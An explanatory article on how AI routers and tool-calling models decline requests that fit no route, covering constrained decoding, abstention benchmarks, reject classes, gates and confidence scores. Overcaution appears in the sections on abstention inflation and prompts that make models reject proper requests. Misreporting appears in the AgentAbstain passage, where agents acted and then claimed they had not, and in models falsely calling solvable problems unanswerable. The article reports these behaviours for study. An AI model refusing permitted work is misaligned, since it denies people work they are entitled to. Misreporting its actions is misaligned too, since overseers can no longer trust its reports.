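For the smallest model in Korean, stopping early lowered abstention accuracy by 20 points and the mask restored almost all of it. A simple before-and-after test would have shown a change of −0.5 points and suggested that the constraint did nothing. Lee examined 698 abstentions that the mask had turned from wrong to right and found that in 545 of them the unmasked output contained no readable answer. None were correct decisions that the scoring rule had rejected because of word order. The mask mostly turned unreadable output into answers, and there is little sign that it improved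 the models' decisions.

The constraint raised accuracy by 7.7 points when averaged over both kinds of item, but the 4B model accounts for all of that gain. This combined accuracy fell in three of the four cases with smaller models, and the four together lost almost 3 points on average. The 4B model's gain mostly came from stopping early. Its tool selection accuracy in English was 12.9% in the free condition, 66.6% when it had to stop at the line break, and 72.5% with the mask. Lee's scoring treats an answer that names two tools as wrong, so the model probably lost points in the free condition for writing too much.

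Constraining a model to a fixed list can reduce abstention even when "None" is on the list, possibly because the model often declines in other words. Suppose it puts 0.50 of its probability on the start of an explanation that nothing fits, 0.30 on tool A and 0.20 on "None". Declining has 0.70 in total, but the constraint masks the explanation, which leaves tool A with 0.60 and "None" with 0.40. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the amount of masked probability strongly predicted damage to abstention above about 0.48, but not below. This fits the proposed cause but doesn't prove it. Lee had also predicted that abstention would fall more in Korean than in English, because more probability would lie outside the English tool names, but it didn't.

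These results come from small models on one inference system, and Lee gave them raw text instead of the chat format they were trained for. In a side test with the chat format, unreadable answers from the smallest model in Korean fell from 65.2% to 1.5%, so a mask would have much less to repair. However, the median share of first-token probability that the mask would remove rose from 0.33 to 1.00 for the 1.7B model in English, because the model tended to restate the question's cue before answering. It's hard to say whether a production router would do better or worse. The absolute scores are also a poor guide, since prompts whose answer was "None" included two worked examples with that answer and the other prompts had no such examples, though this doesn't affect the differences between conditions.

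### Options that go unused

Even in the free condition, Lee's models declined only 57% to 77% of requests that didn't fit any tool. Larger models have the same weakness to some degree. Anthropic tells developers in its cookbook that Claude can be "over-eager to call tools" under the "auto" setting.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should act in one task and refuse or ask in the other, where something makes the action wrong, such as a missing tool or a contradiction in the instructions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and guessing at random scores at most 25%.

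No model reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better at abstaining. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7% against 43.6%. (The tests date from May 2026 or earlier, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra, the model in OpenAI's current examples.)

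For a router, though, the breakdown by category is more informative than the average. Of the eight categories, models did best when the agent lacked a suitable tool, averaging 67%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 96.7%. They averaged only 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted, and no model scored above 54% when the request was ambiguous. A strong current model would therefore probably detect that the shop has no dentist tool. It might be less reliable with the ambiguous "Refund me for the parcel that never came", where the best response may be to ask for clarification.

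The scoring also exaggerates the danger, because it requires an agent to say that it is declining. In 17.8% of the runs where it should have abstained, the agent took no harmful action but didn't tell the user that it was declining. In 19.7%, it neither held back nor declined. In a further 2.6%, it acted and then claimed that it hadn't. In some runs, agents cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A router has the same problem if it reports doubt only after sending a request onward.

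Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should handle and refuse, and included a standard reply for anything off topic. They then asked the assistants questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on academic subjects. They also had a language model rewrite each question to look like part of the assistant's job. A question about writing 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction became a request to classify "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit.

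| Model | Accepts proper requests | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

All 20 open-weight models in the study had trouble. The paper's conclusion that every model it evaluated is "highly operationally unsafe" is fair to most of them, but not to the models in the last two rows. The disguised questions are a harsher test than normal traffic, since few customers will disguise a question about fractions as an audit. Still, these questions resemble the one about jobs in the shop's shipping department.

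When Lei and colleagues added a line after each question telling the model to forget the preceding text and focus on its system prompt, Llama's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4.2% to 85.4%, while it still accepted 98.3% of proper requests. The same line cut Gemma 3 (27B)'s acceptance of proper requests from 73.7% to 37.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 96.7% to 56.6%. A prompt that reduces forced routing in one model can cause over-abstention in another, so developers need to test both disguised and proper requests whenever they change models.

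Multiple-choice exams test the choice alone, without tools or system prompts. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) took MMLU questions with four options and replaced the correct one with "None of the above", which then became the correct answer. The average accuracy of 28 models fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3 did best, but fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. Several small models fell below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that they were avoiding the option. Students also do worse on such questions. In one experiment the paper cites, their average fell from 61.4% to 41.8%.

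The drop was smallest in mathematics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can compute the answer first and then see that it isn't on the list, whereas in subjects like business ethics it has to compare the options with each other. Similarly, a router might more easily notice that no route provides what the customer wants if it writes down the request before looking at the routes. The wording of the option also affects accuracy. GPT-4o mini got 37.6% right when the option read "Answer not found" and 49.4% when it read that none of the options were correct. These models are old, and the better results in AgentAbstain's missing-tool category suggest that newer ones have improved, though the two tests are too different to compare directly.

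### Options that models use too often

Tam and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3 (8B) less likely to avoid "None of the above" by fine-tuning it on questions where that option was sometimes correct. The best method was direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers. It raised accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "None of the above" was correct, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when that option was wrong. The original 64.1% was partly a result of the model avoiding "None of the above", since ruling out that wrong option leaves a one in three chance of guessing correctly.

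Other models tend to abstain even without such training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested three commercial models on logic problems whose conclusions were all either true or false. When "Unknown" was added as a possible answer, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on a set of artificial logic problems fell from 61.9% to 23.2%.

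Ling and colleagues call this abstention inflation, and argue that the extra option triggers it regardless of its wording. When they replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Cerulean", the models chose those almost as often. When they reran the declined problems without the extra option, the models answered about 66% of them correctly. In their view, the models had abstained on problems they could solve.

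The 66% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would be right 50% of the time. If a model solves a share k of the problems and guesses the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, which gives k = 0.32. On that rough assumption, the model would have been guessing on about two-thirds of the problems where it abstained, and declining those seems reasonable. The models that answered "Cerulean" may also have been uncertain and used whatever way of declining was available. One wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would use the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". Abstention also rose with the number of reasoning steps a problem needed, as we would expect if the models were uncertain.

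Some of this abstention looks like an artefact. Abstention could exceed 20% even on problems that need only one to three steps. Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to read the models' written reasoning and found that in 40.6% of unnecessary abstentions, the reasoning had reached the correct answer before the model wrote "Unknown". When asked to explain their abstentions, the models nearly always responded that the problem was unanswerable, which was false in every case. A router's explanation for declining may therefore be poor evidence of whether the request was out of scope. The problem was smaller in larger models. Instruction tuning made Google's small Gemma 4 models abstain much more, but this difference mostly disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

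When "Unknown" was added to ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models chose it only 0.2% to 7.4% of the time, depending on the model and the exam. A list of routes looks more like a multiple-choice question than a true-or-false one, so the shop's router is probably more likely to ignore the option than to overuse it. A separate gate that checks only whether any route fits could have the opposite problem. Ling and colleagues found that relabelling the true-or-false answers A, B and C didn't reduce abstention, so format alone doesn't explain the difference, but they don't identify the cause.

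### When an added option changes the answer

Adding "none" to the list fixes the example in which the model gave it 0.90, because the mask no longer removes the most probable answer. Now suppose that the model gives 0.35 to "none", 0.39 to tool A and 0.26 to tool B. Without the "none" option, masking again produces 0.60 and 0.40, and the model calls tool A. With the option, it still calls tool A, since 0.39 is the highest of the three. A router that always takes the most probable answer abstains only when "none" ranks first, so it doesn't abstain here even though "none" is only 0.04 behind. A developer who can read the token probabilities could set a lower threshold for abstaining.

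The option can also cause errors on in-scope requests. In Tam and colleagues' tests, average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4% when "None of the above" replaced one of the wrong answers. If a router with the same error rates received 100 requests, 10 of them out of scope, it would get all 10 wrong when forced to choose. With the option, it would correctly decline 3 or 4 of them but get about 6 more of the 90 in-scope requests wrong. Total accuracy would improve only if more than about 15% of requests were out of scope.

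Exam questions differ from customer requests, and a newer model should do better on both counts. The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. If the 6 lost requests went to a fallback, those customers only had to ask again, but without the option, the 3 or 4 customers whom the router correctly turned away might each have had a parcel delayed until Friday.

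## Adding a "none of these" answer or a separate gate

A router needs a way to indicate that no route fits. Developers can add "none" as another class, build a router that can return an empty set of routes, or use a gate, a separate component that decides whether any route applies.

| Design | What developers train | Output when nothing fits | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | One classifier, on examples of every route plus out-of-scope examples | The label "none" | Out-of-scope requests unlike the examples |
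| Null route | One router that can pick several routes or none, on examples of both | An empty set | No later component checks the requests it misses |
| Separate gate | A yes-or-no component, sometimes on in-scope examples alone | "No", and the router never runs | The gate turns away requests that the router would have handled |

### One more class

With an extra class, the shop's classifier has four logits instead of three, and the softmax divides probability among billing, shipping, returns and "none". The developer also has to collect messages that belong to no route, to give the classifier the contrasting examples that ordinary training lacks.

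CLINC150, the dataset of 150 intents that Larson and colleagues released in 2019, became the standard test of this. It has 100 training queries for each intent and 1,200 out-of-scope queries, of which 1,000 are for testing and only 100 for training. Some out-of-scope queries are crowd workers' failed attempts to write in-scope ones. The rest came from prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt contributed more than four queries, and the researchers put all of a prompt's queries in either the training or the test set, so a classifier can't do well just by memorising the topics of its out-of-scope training examples.

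They compared an extra class, a threshold on the classifier's probability, and a two-stage version that runs a yes-or-no gate first. The table shows results for BERT, a pre-trained text encoder, and Rasa, a toolkit for building assistants. Rasa had the highest recall, which here means the share of out-of-scope queries that the system declined.

| Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
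|---|---|---|
| BERT, extra class, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT, extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Rasa, extra class, 250 out-of-scope examples | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| BERT, threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| BERT, gate, 250 out-of-scope and 1,000 in-scope examples | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| BERT, gate, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences added | 96.0% | 40.4% |

Recall also rose, though only slightly for some models, when the researchers halved the number of in-scope training queries. They concluded that the proportion of out-of-scope examples matters. It likely matters because a classifier learns how common each class is. In-scope queries outnumber out-of-scope ones 150 to 1 in the full training set but only 4.5 to 1 in the test set, so the odds of "none" are about 33 times higher in testing. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate for its training mix,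 a query with a 5% probability of "none" would have a 64% probability under the test mix, but the classifier would still send it to a route.

The same method still gives a similar result. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) trained RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT, on the version with 250 out-of-scope examples. It declined 58.1% of the out-of-scope test queries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, declined 85.6% with no training examples, using only a prompt that listed the intents and allowed the answer "oos".

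Recall shows only part of the difference. The paper also gives each system's in-scope accuracy and F1 score, which combines recall with precision. From these we can estimate what happened to all 5,500 queries.

| Outcome | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, right route | 4,320 | 4,014 |
| In scope, wrong route | about 170 | about 330 |
| In scope, declined | about 10 | about 160 |
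| Out of scope, declined | 581 | 856 |
| Out of scope, sent to a route | 419 | 144 |

RoBERTa almost never declined a request that it should have routed. A lower threshold for choosing "none" would probably have caught many of the 419 out-of-scope requests it routed, while declining few valid ones. Claude sent fewer requests to a wrong route overall, about 470 against RoBERTa's 590, in a test where 18% of the queries were out of scope. If that share fell below about 11% and the error rates stayed the same, RoBERTa would misroute fewer requests than Claude. RoBERTa was also faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per request against almost a second for Claude.

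Rodrigues and Vas tested only one language model and one encoder, and a larger model might do better. But CLINC150 has been public since 2019, so Claude may have been trained on some of it.

The prompt's wording also affects what "none" means. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) distinguishes abstaining "if you are unsure" from abstaining "if none of the given choices is correct". "Refund me for the parcel that never came" may be hard to route, but at least one of the shop's routes is correct for it. A developer who wants customers to be asked a clarifying question in such cases needs the "unsure" wording, or both.

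Scores on CLINC150 can be compared only when the test is the same. *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) trains on no out-of-scope examples and on only 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents. It moves all 1,200 out-of-scope examples into the test set. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that some earlier work on grouping texts with language models drops the out-of-scope queries.

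### Why no set of negatives is complete

Out-of-scope requests needn't resemble one another the way shipping requests do. If the shop trains its "none" class on messages about dentists, weather and football, "Is your shipping department hiring?" still looks more like a shipping request than like any of those. More examples help, as BERT's rise from 40.3% to 59.2% suggests, but they cover only the topics someone thought to include.

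Out-of-scope training examples can also go out of date. "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope until the assistant gets a contacts feature, and then its training label is wrong. The classifier needs retraining before it can use the new route. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of CLINC150's intents and tested it on the other half, where it scored 0% because it had no outputs for them. Claude scored 93.9% on the same queries when its prompt listed the new intents.

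Outlier exposure makes the choice of negatives less critical. In this method, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, developers take a large and varied collection of unrelated data and train the classifier to spread its probability evenly on it. The classifier doesn't need an extra class, because a threshold on the top probability can then separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. For a training example x with correct label y and an outlier x′, the loss is

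−ln p_y(x) + λ × [−(ln p₁(x′) + … + ln p_K(x′)) / K]

where K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. If the dentist request is an outlier, its probabilities of 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 make the expression in square brackets 1.48. The minimum is ln 3, or 1.10, which it reaches when each route gets a third. Training therefore pushes shipping's 0.74 down towards 0.33.

The researchers trained three text classifiers with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, then tested them on other unfamiliar text. The AUROC of a newsgroup post classifier rose from 0.827 to 0.977. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar text, the share of familiar posts it wrongly flagged fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. A film review classifier's AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.893. The outliers didn't have to resemble the test inputs, which is encouraging for a developer who can't predict what customers will ask.

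The outlier examples had to be varied. An image classifier improved when the number of outlier classes went from 10 to 30, but hardly at all beyond that. Adding noise to familiar examples taught the network to recognise the noise and little else. For text, results were better when the researchers processed the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar data, because otherwise the network could use an easy cue to tell the two apart.

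This may explain the last row of the CLINC150 table. Larson and colleagues gave their BERT gate 14,750 Wikipedia sentences as extra negatives, and its recall was lower than when they balanced the data by using fewer in-scope queries. A gate can tell an encyclopaedia sentence from a customer's message without learning which messages are in scope. The sentences did help three simpler classifiers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried outlier exposure on classifiers with a reject class, but these still detected outliers less well than an ordinary classifier's top probability did. This is a reason to use a score rather than an extra class to find unfamiliar inputs. However, a router's unfamiliar inputs include some that the shop wants to accept, such as the joke about the parcel on holiday.

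### An empty set of routes

Some requests need more than one destination, so some routers return a set of routes. These routers can decline a request by returning an empty set. In a common version, each route gets a yes-or-no probability, 1 / [1 + exp(−z)], which depends only on that route's logit, z. The dentist's logits of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.0 would give probabilities of 0.88, 0.62 and 0.50. Subtracting 6 from each logit would lower the probabilities to 0.02, 0.004 and 0.002, and the router would select nothing. A softmax would give the same probabilities before and after the subtraction.

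*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, RouteGuard, that checks conversations with AI systems for safety violations. Its router, a language model, chooses which of five specialist models should check each conversation. The specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. The router writes a set of domains, such as agent and cyber. For a harmless conversation it writes an empty set, which the paper calls the null route.

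A model still needs training examples for which the empty set is the correct answer. About half of the 32,460 conversations in Mo and colleagues' benchmark are safe, whereas even the larger CLINC150 training set has only 250 out-of-scope queries among 15,250.

How the system handles an empty set matters just as much. In the shop it would lead to a fallback, but in RouteGuard it means "safe", so a threat that the router misses goes through unchecked. Sending a safe input to a specialist is less serious, because the specialist can also answer "none" and correct the mistake.

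RouteGuard's largest router, with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified 89.2% of test conversations as safe or unsafe, with an F1 of 91.5% for unsafe ones. On conversations from two sources it hadn't trained on, accuracy was 87.1% but F1 fell to 66.3%. Some of that fall probably reflects rarer threats, because the two figures imply that between 13% and 26% of the new conversations were unsafe, compared with at least 58% in the first test. The system could have missed anywhere from none to about half of the new threats and still produced these results. Mo and colleagues don't report a separate error rate for the null route, which is the figure a buyer of such a system would most want.

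LlamaGuard3-8B, a single fine-tuned model, had an F1 of 66.1% on the new sources, almost the same as RouteGuard's. RouteGuard was clearly better at identifying the type of violation, which is its main purpose. There is much weaker evidence that its null route is better at recognising harmless input.

The null route also depends on the current list of threats. During training, a conversation that violates none of the 15 listed categories counts as safe, even if it belongs to an unlisted type of threat. To add a type, Mo and colleagues train a new specialist and update the router on a 20% sample of data from all domains.

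### A gate before the router

A gate decides separately whether a request is in scope, so developers can give it different training data or a different model. It may not need out-of-scope examples. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) groups each intent's training sentences into clusters and draws a boundary around each one. The gate rejects any request that falls outside every boundary, and only accepted requests reach the router.

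They report better out-of-scope F1 scores than seven earlier methods, but the boundaries have to be tight. On CLINC150, each boundary is set at the average distance from the cluster's centre plus half a standard deviation. If the distances followed a bell curve, about 31% of a cluster's own training sentences would fall outside its boundary, though some of them might fall inside a neighbouring cluster's.

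A gate adds errors that the router can't undo. If the gate passes 95% of in-scope requests and the router sends 95% of those to the right place, only about 90% of in-scope requests end up there. A separate gate also isn't guaranteed to decline out-of-scope requests better than an extra class does. Given the same 250 out-of-scope training examples, Larson and colleagues' BERT gate declined at best 46.5% of out-of-scope queries, while BERT with an extra class declined 59.2%. A gate is more likely to help if it has information that the router lacks.

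### A gate for 70 device actions

Lee's study of a router for 70 actions on a device compares designs with and without a gate. Lee wrote 300 requests in both Korean and English, 600 in all. Of the 600, 330 call for one of the actions, 60 leave out a detail that the action needs, 60 are small talk, and 150 should go to a server. The server requests are split equally among outside services, device functions missing from the catalogue, and jobs with several steps. Mistakes can matter because 51 of the 70 actions change something on the device.

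| Result | Keyword retrieval alone | Single-pool ladder | Separate gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server requests sent to a local action | 134 of 150 | 54 of 150 | 12 of 150 |
| All requests sent to the server | 5 of 600 | 85 of 600 | 141 of 600 |
| Unwarranted actions that change the device | 269 of 600 | 184 of 600 | 43 of 600 |
| Exactly right | 36.7% | 50.8% | 59.2% |

The ladder applies fixed rules, BM25 keyword retrieval, and an encoder in turn to a single pool of options. The gated version uses an encoder only to decide whether the catalogue covers the request. If it does, BM25 picks the action. If not, a fixed rule separates small talk from requests for the server. The drop from 54 errors with the ladder to 12 with the gate is the fairer measure of the gate's effect, because both systems have an encoder.

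BM25 already produces scores, so using them for the gate would save the cost of an encoder. Lee tested how well they separate paraphrased requests for catalogue actions from requests outside the catalogue:

| Signal for the gate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Six features of the BM25 scores, one at a time | 0.480 to 0.610 |
| Those six features combined | 0.587 |
| The six features and the request's length | 0.697 |
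| The request's length alone | 0.741 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.806 |

BM25 scores a request by the three-character sequences it shares with the catalogue. Paraphrases and requests for things the device can't do both share few of these sequences, so both get low scores. The encoder represents texts by meaning, so it can place a paraphrase near the right action even if they have no words in common. Lee used the encoder "frozen", meaning as released, without training it on these requests.

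Most of the 0.697 comes from length, and adding the BM25 features to length made the ranking worse. Length is also a poor signal, as Lee acknowledges, because it partly reflects how he wrote the requests. Therefore, 0.587 is a better estimate of what the retrieval scores contribute. The encoder, at 0.806, still ranks a request from outside the catalogue above a paraphrased one about a fifth of the time.

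Recalibrating the combined score didn't help. Platt scaling left its AUROC at 0.696, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.685. Isotonic regression fits a step function, which can give different scores the same value and so lose some of the ranking.

Lee needed accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking, because the final system asks the user to confirm an action when the gate's score is in a middle range. Before recalibration, the BM25 gate's probabilities for paraphrases were off by 0.922 in the worst range of scores. With errors that large, the system would ask for confirmation on the wrong requests.

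Lee chose a system that combines BM25, the encoder gate and the confirmation step. It kept 376 of the 600 requests on the device, including 9 of the 150 that should have gone to the server. Lee's rules allowed at most nine such errors, and he chose the settings that kept the most requests local within that limit. A perfect router would have kept 450 local, so the system sent the server at least 83 requests that the device should have handled, although in some of those cases BM25 had picked the wrong action and the user had rejected it.

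A request kept local can also be handled incorrectly. The final choice was exactly right for 387 of the 600, or 64.5%. The gate can't fix BM25's poor choices on paraphrases. Replacing BM25 with a stronger encoder got nine more requests right, but took 14 times as long and used three times the memory, so Lee decided against it.

Lee also cites an independent rewrite of Needle 2, a small tool-calling model with separate parts for choosing a tool and for declining. The rewrite's developers left out the part for declining and warn that their version "will not decline". It still names the right tool 90.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the official version.

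These results come from one author, who wrote all the requests and chose the catalogue, the proportion of paraphrases and the 25% share of server requests. The users who confirmed actions were simulated, and in the main results they always approved the right action and rejected every other. Real users will sometimes press "yes" without reading, so the size of the gate's benefit may be quite different in a real product. The finding that keyword scores can't separate paraphrases from requests for missing actions seems more likely to hold there, because it follows from how BM25 works.

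### A longer list or a catch-all route

The shop could add routes for common requests that its list doesn't cover. If many customers ask about jobs, a careers route is the right answer, and a record of declined requests would show that it was needed. But somebody must build each new destination, and some requests will always remain outside the list. Lee calculated that even if the device had all the missing functions and could plan tasks with several steps, 92 of the 150 server requests would still need the server.

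A longer list also makes the existing routes harder to tell apart. BM25 found the right action for 82.5% of paraphrased requests when it had 7 candidates, but only 51.2% when it had 70. The frozen encoder's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 60.8%. The number of candidates hardly mattered for requests in the catalogue's own words. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found a similar effect on abstention. In one of its two conversation datasets, every language model tested detected out-of-scope intents better when it had fewer labels to choose from.

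Xu and colleagues found that the out-of-scope F1 of every method they tested fell as they made more of the intents known. This seems to add further evidence, though part of the drop could come from the metric. A detector that catches 90% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejects 10% of the others has an F1 of 0.93 if three-quarters of the requests are out of scope, but 0.82 if only a quarter are.

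Another proposal is a single catch-all route called "other". With a trained classifier, this is the same as the extra class and needs the same examples. With keyword retrieval, it hardly works. Lee's pool included a server option described as "External service or unsupported multistep task". A customer who wants a dentist is unlikely to use any of those words, and BM25 alone chose the option for only 5 of the 600 requests.

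A catch-all also needs a destination. If "other" requests go to a general-purpose agent with access to the shop's tools, that agent may reschedule the parcel just as the shipping agent did. If they go to a person, the dentist request joins the same queue as the ambiguous refund and the joke about the parcel, and that person has to read all three to find out that only the dentist request is unrelated to the shop.

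## Scores that tell a router when to doubt itself

Thresholds and many gates rely on a score. Developers can choose among several kinds, which detect different problems and vary widely in cost.

| Score | What it mainly detects | What it needs | Extra cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability or margin | Two or more routes that fit about equally well | The logits | Almost none |
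| Energy | Weak evidence for every route | The logits | Almost none |
| Distance | Requests unlike the training examples | The classifier's internal features, plus statistics or examples from training | A comparison with each route, or a search through the examples |
| Disagreement | Requests that the training data left unsettled | Several models, or several runs of one | A full run for each |
| Stated confidence | Doubt that a language model can put into words | A model that follows instructions | A few tokens |
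| Trained confidence token | Requests like those the model got wrong in training | Labelled examples and access to the model's weights | One token |

### Three scores from the same logits

The margin is the difference between the two highest logits, z₁ − z₂. Like the top softmax probability, it falls when the second route's logit gets close to the first's, and it stays the same when every logit shifts by the same amount.

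The energy score keeps that level. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) gives the formula as

E = −T × ln[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

where T is a constant, usually 1. Strong evidence for any route makes E very negative, so it's easier to read with the sign reversed, as in this table. The first two rows are the pair of requests from earlier that the softmax couldn't tell apart.

| Request | Logits | Top probability | Margin | Energy, sign reversed |
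|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong match for one route | 9, 6, 5.5 | 0.926 | 3 | 9.08 |
| Weak match for every route | 1, −2, −2.5 | 0.926 | 3 | 1.08 |
| "Refund me for the parcel that never came" | 9, 9, 5.5 | 0.49 | 0 | 9.71 |

The energy scores of the first two requests differ by 8, the same amount as their logits. But the ambiguous refund request gets the best energy score, because two routes match it strongly. The top probability and the margin detect that ambiguity but miss the weak match.

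The two scores are closely related. *VOLTA* (2026) points out that subtracting the top logit from every logit makes the energy formula give the logarithm of the top probability. In the first row, that is ln 0.926, or −0.08. Without the subtraction, the formula gives −9.08, which is lower by the top logit, 9. Energy therefore mostly measures how high the top logit is.

That height is informative only if it has a consistent meaning, which ordinary training doesn't require. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the features of four existing image networks and measured how well each score ranked right labels above wrong ones. Across four datasets, the average AUROC was 0.876 for the top probability, 0.874 for the margin and 0.784 for energy. They attribute energy's poor result to the linear classifiers,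 whose logits had no reliable scale.

Energy isn't reliably better on unfamiliar images either. In one of their harder tests, Li and colleagues used thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. With the older ResNet-50 network, 77.4% of unfamiliar images were also accepted when the score was the top probability, and 77.8% when it was energy. Energy did slightly better with a newer network, ConvNeXt V2-L, where it accepted 66.3% of unfamiliar images and top probability accepted 69.6%.

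### Distance from the training examples

A classifier computes its logits from a list of numbers called features, and distance scores use those features directly. This might help because, as *CORE* (2026) explains, logits reflect only the part of the features that the classifier uses to separate its classes, so anything unusual in the rest doesn't affect them.

The best-known version is the Mahalanobis distance. A developer first averages the features of each route's training examples to get that route's mean, μ. The developer then estimates one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how the features vary around those means. For a new request with features x, the distance to a route is

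√[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

and the score is the distance to the nearest route. The covariance matrix turns raw distances into multiples of the usual spread. Suppose that the shop's requests have two unrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A request that differs from the shipping mean by 2 on the first feature is at a distance of 1, which is ordinary. If it differs by 2 on the second, the distance is 4, which is very unusual.

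Estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes plenty of data. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance beat its rivals at detecting unknown intents in 2021 but works poorly with few examples. With five examples for each of 150 intents, a developer has 750 examples, and estimating the 150 means leaves 600 independent deviations. A typical encoder has 768 features, so it needs at least 768 independent deviations. With fewer, Σ has no inverse and the formula fails. The paper's remedy is shrinkage, which blends the unreliable estimate of Σ with a simpler matrix.

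A nearest-neighbour score avoids the matrix by measuring the distance from the new request to the closest stored training examples. *CORE* describes a weakness called hubness, in which a few training examples become the nearest neighbours of many inputs. An unfamiliar request can then seem close to the training data when it isn't.

Distance scores and logit scores both get worse when the training data come from a single narrow domain, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection, according to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026). The paper argues that standard benchmarks hide the problem because their training images are varied. A shop's customer messages are also a narrow domain, so these scores may work less well for its router than published results suggest.

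### Disagreement among several models

Suppose a router gives shipping and billing a probability of 0.5 each. A developer can't tell from the probabilities alone why they are tied. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that the input may belong equally to both classes, or the model may have had too little evidence to decide.

Several models, trained separately from different random starting points, can help. If the training data contain many similar messages, split evenly between the two routes, every model should give about 0.5. If they contain nothing similar, the models may extrapolate differently, so that one gives shipping 0.95 and another 0.05. A common measure of the difference is

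disagreement = H(the models' average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

where H is the entropy, −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₖ ln pₖ), which is highest for an even spread. In both cases, the average prediction is 0.5 for each route, with an entropy of 0.69. Two models that both predict 0.5 have an entropy of 0.69 each, so the disagreement is zero. The models that predict 0.95 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.20 each, so the disagreement is 0.49.

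A simpler method compares only the models' top choices, but it counts two models as agreeing whenever they pick the same route, however much their probabilities differ. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that this method gave a weaker signal of unfamiliar images than the entropy formula.

Disagreement is useful only if the models make different mistakes. Kalita and Singh combined five final layers that shared the rest of a network, and the AUROC for detecting errors rose only from 0.851 to 0.854. Separate language models may differ more. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even in the 5% of cases where a language model's own uncertainty was lowest, disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong. Some earlier systems consult other models only when the first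 model's uncertainty is high, so they would miss these errors.

Another way to look for disagreement is to run one model on slightly altered copies of an input. Kalita and Singh altered images in six mild ways, including rotation and blurring, then scored each prediction by how often the label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. This score took 8 to 15 times as much computing as the top probability and was worse at detecting errors in every family of models they tested.

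Their explanation is that an alteration can change the label only if it shifts the logits enough to close the margin. Most of the images whose labels changed therefore had small margins to begin with, and those margins can be calculated from the original logits. Among images with similar margins, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.515. The result may not hold for text, because rewording a customer's message changes more than blurring a photograph does.

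### Two kinds of doubt, tested on the same models

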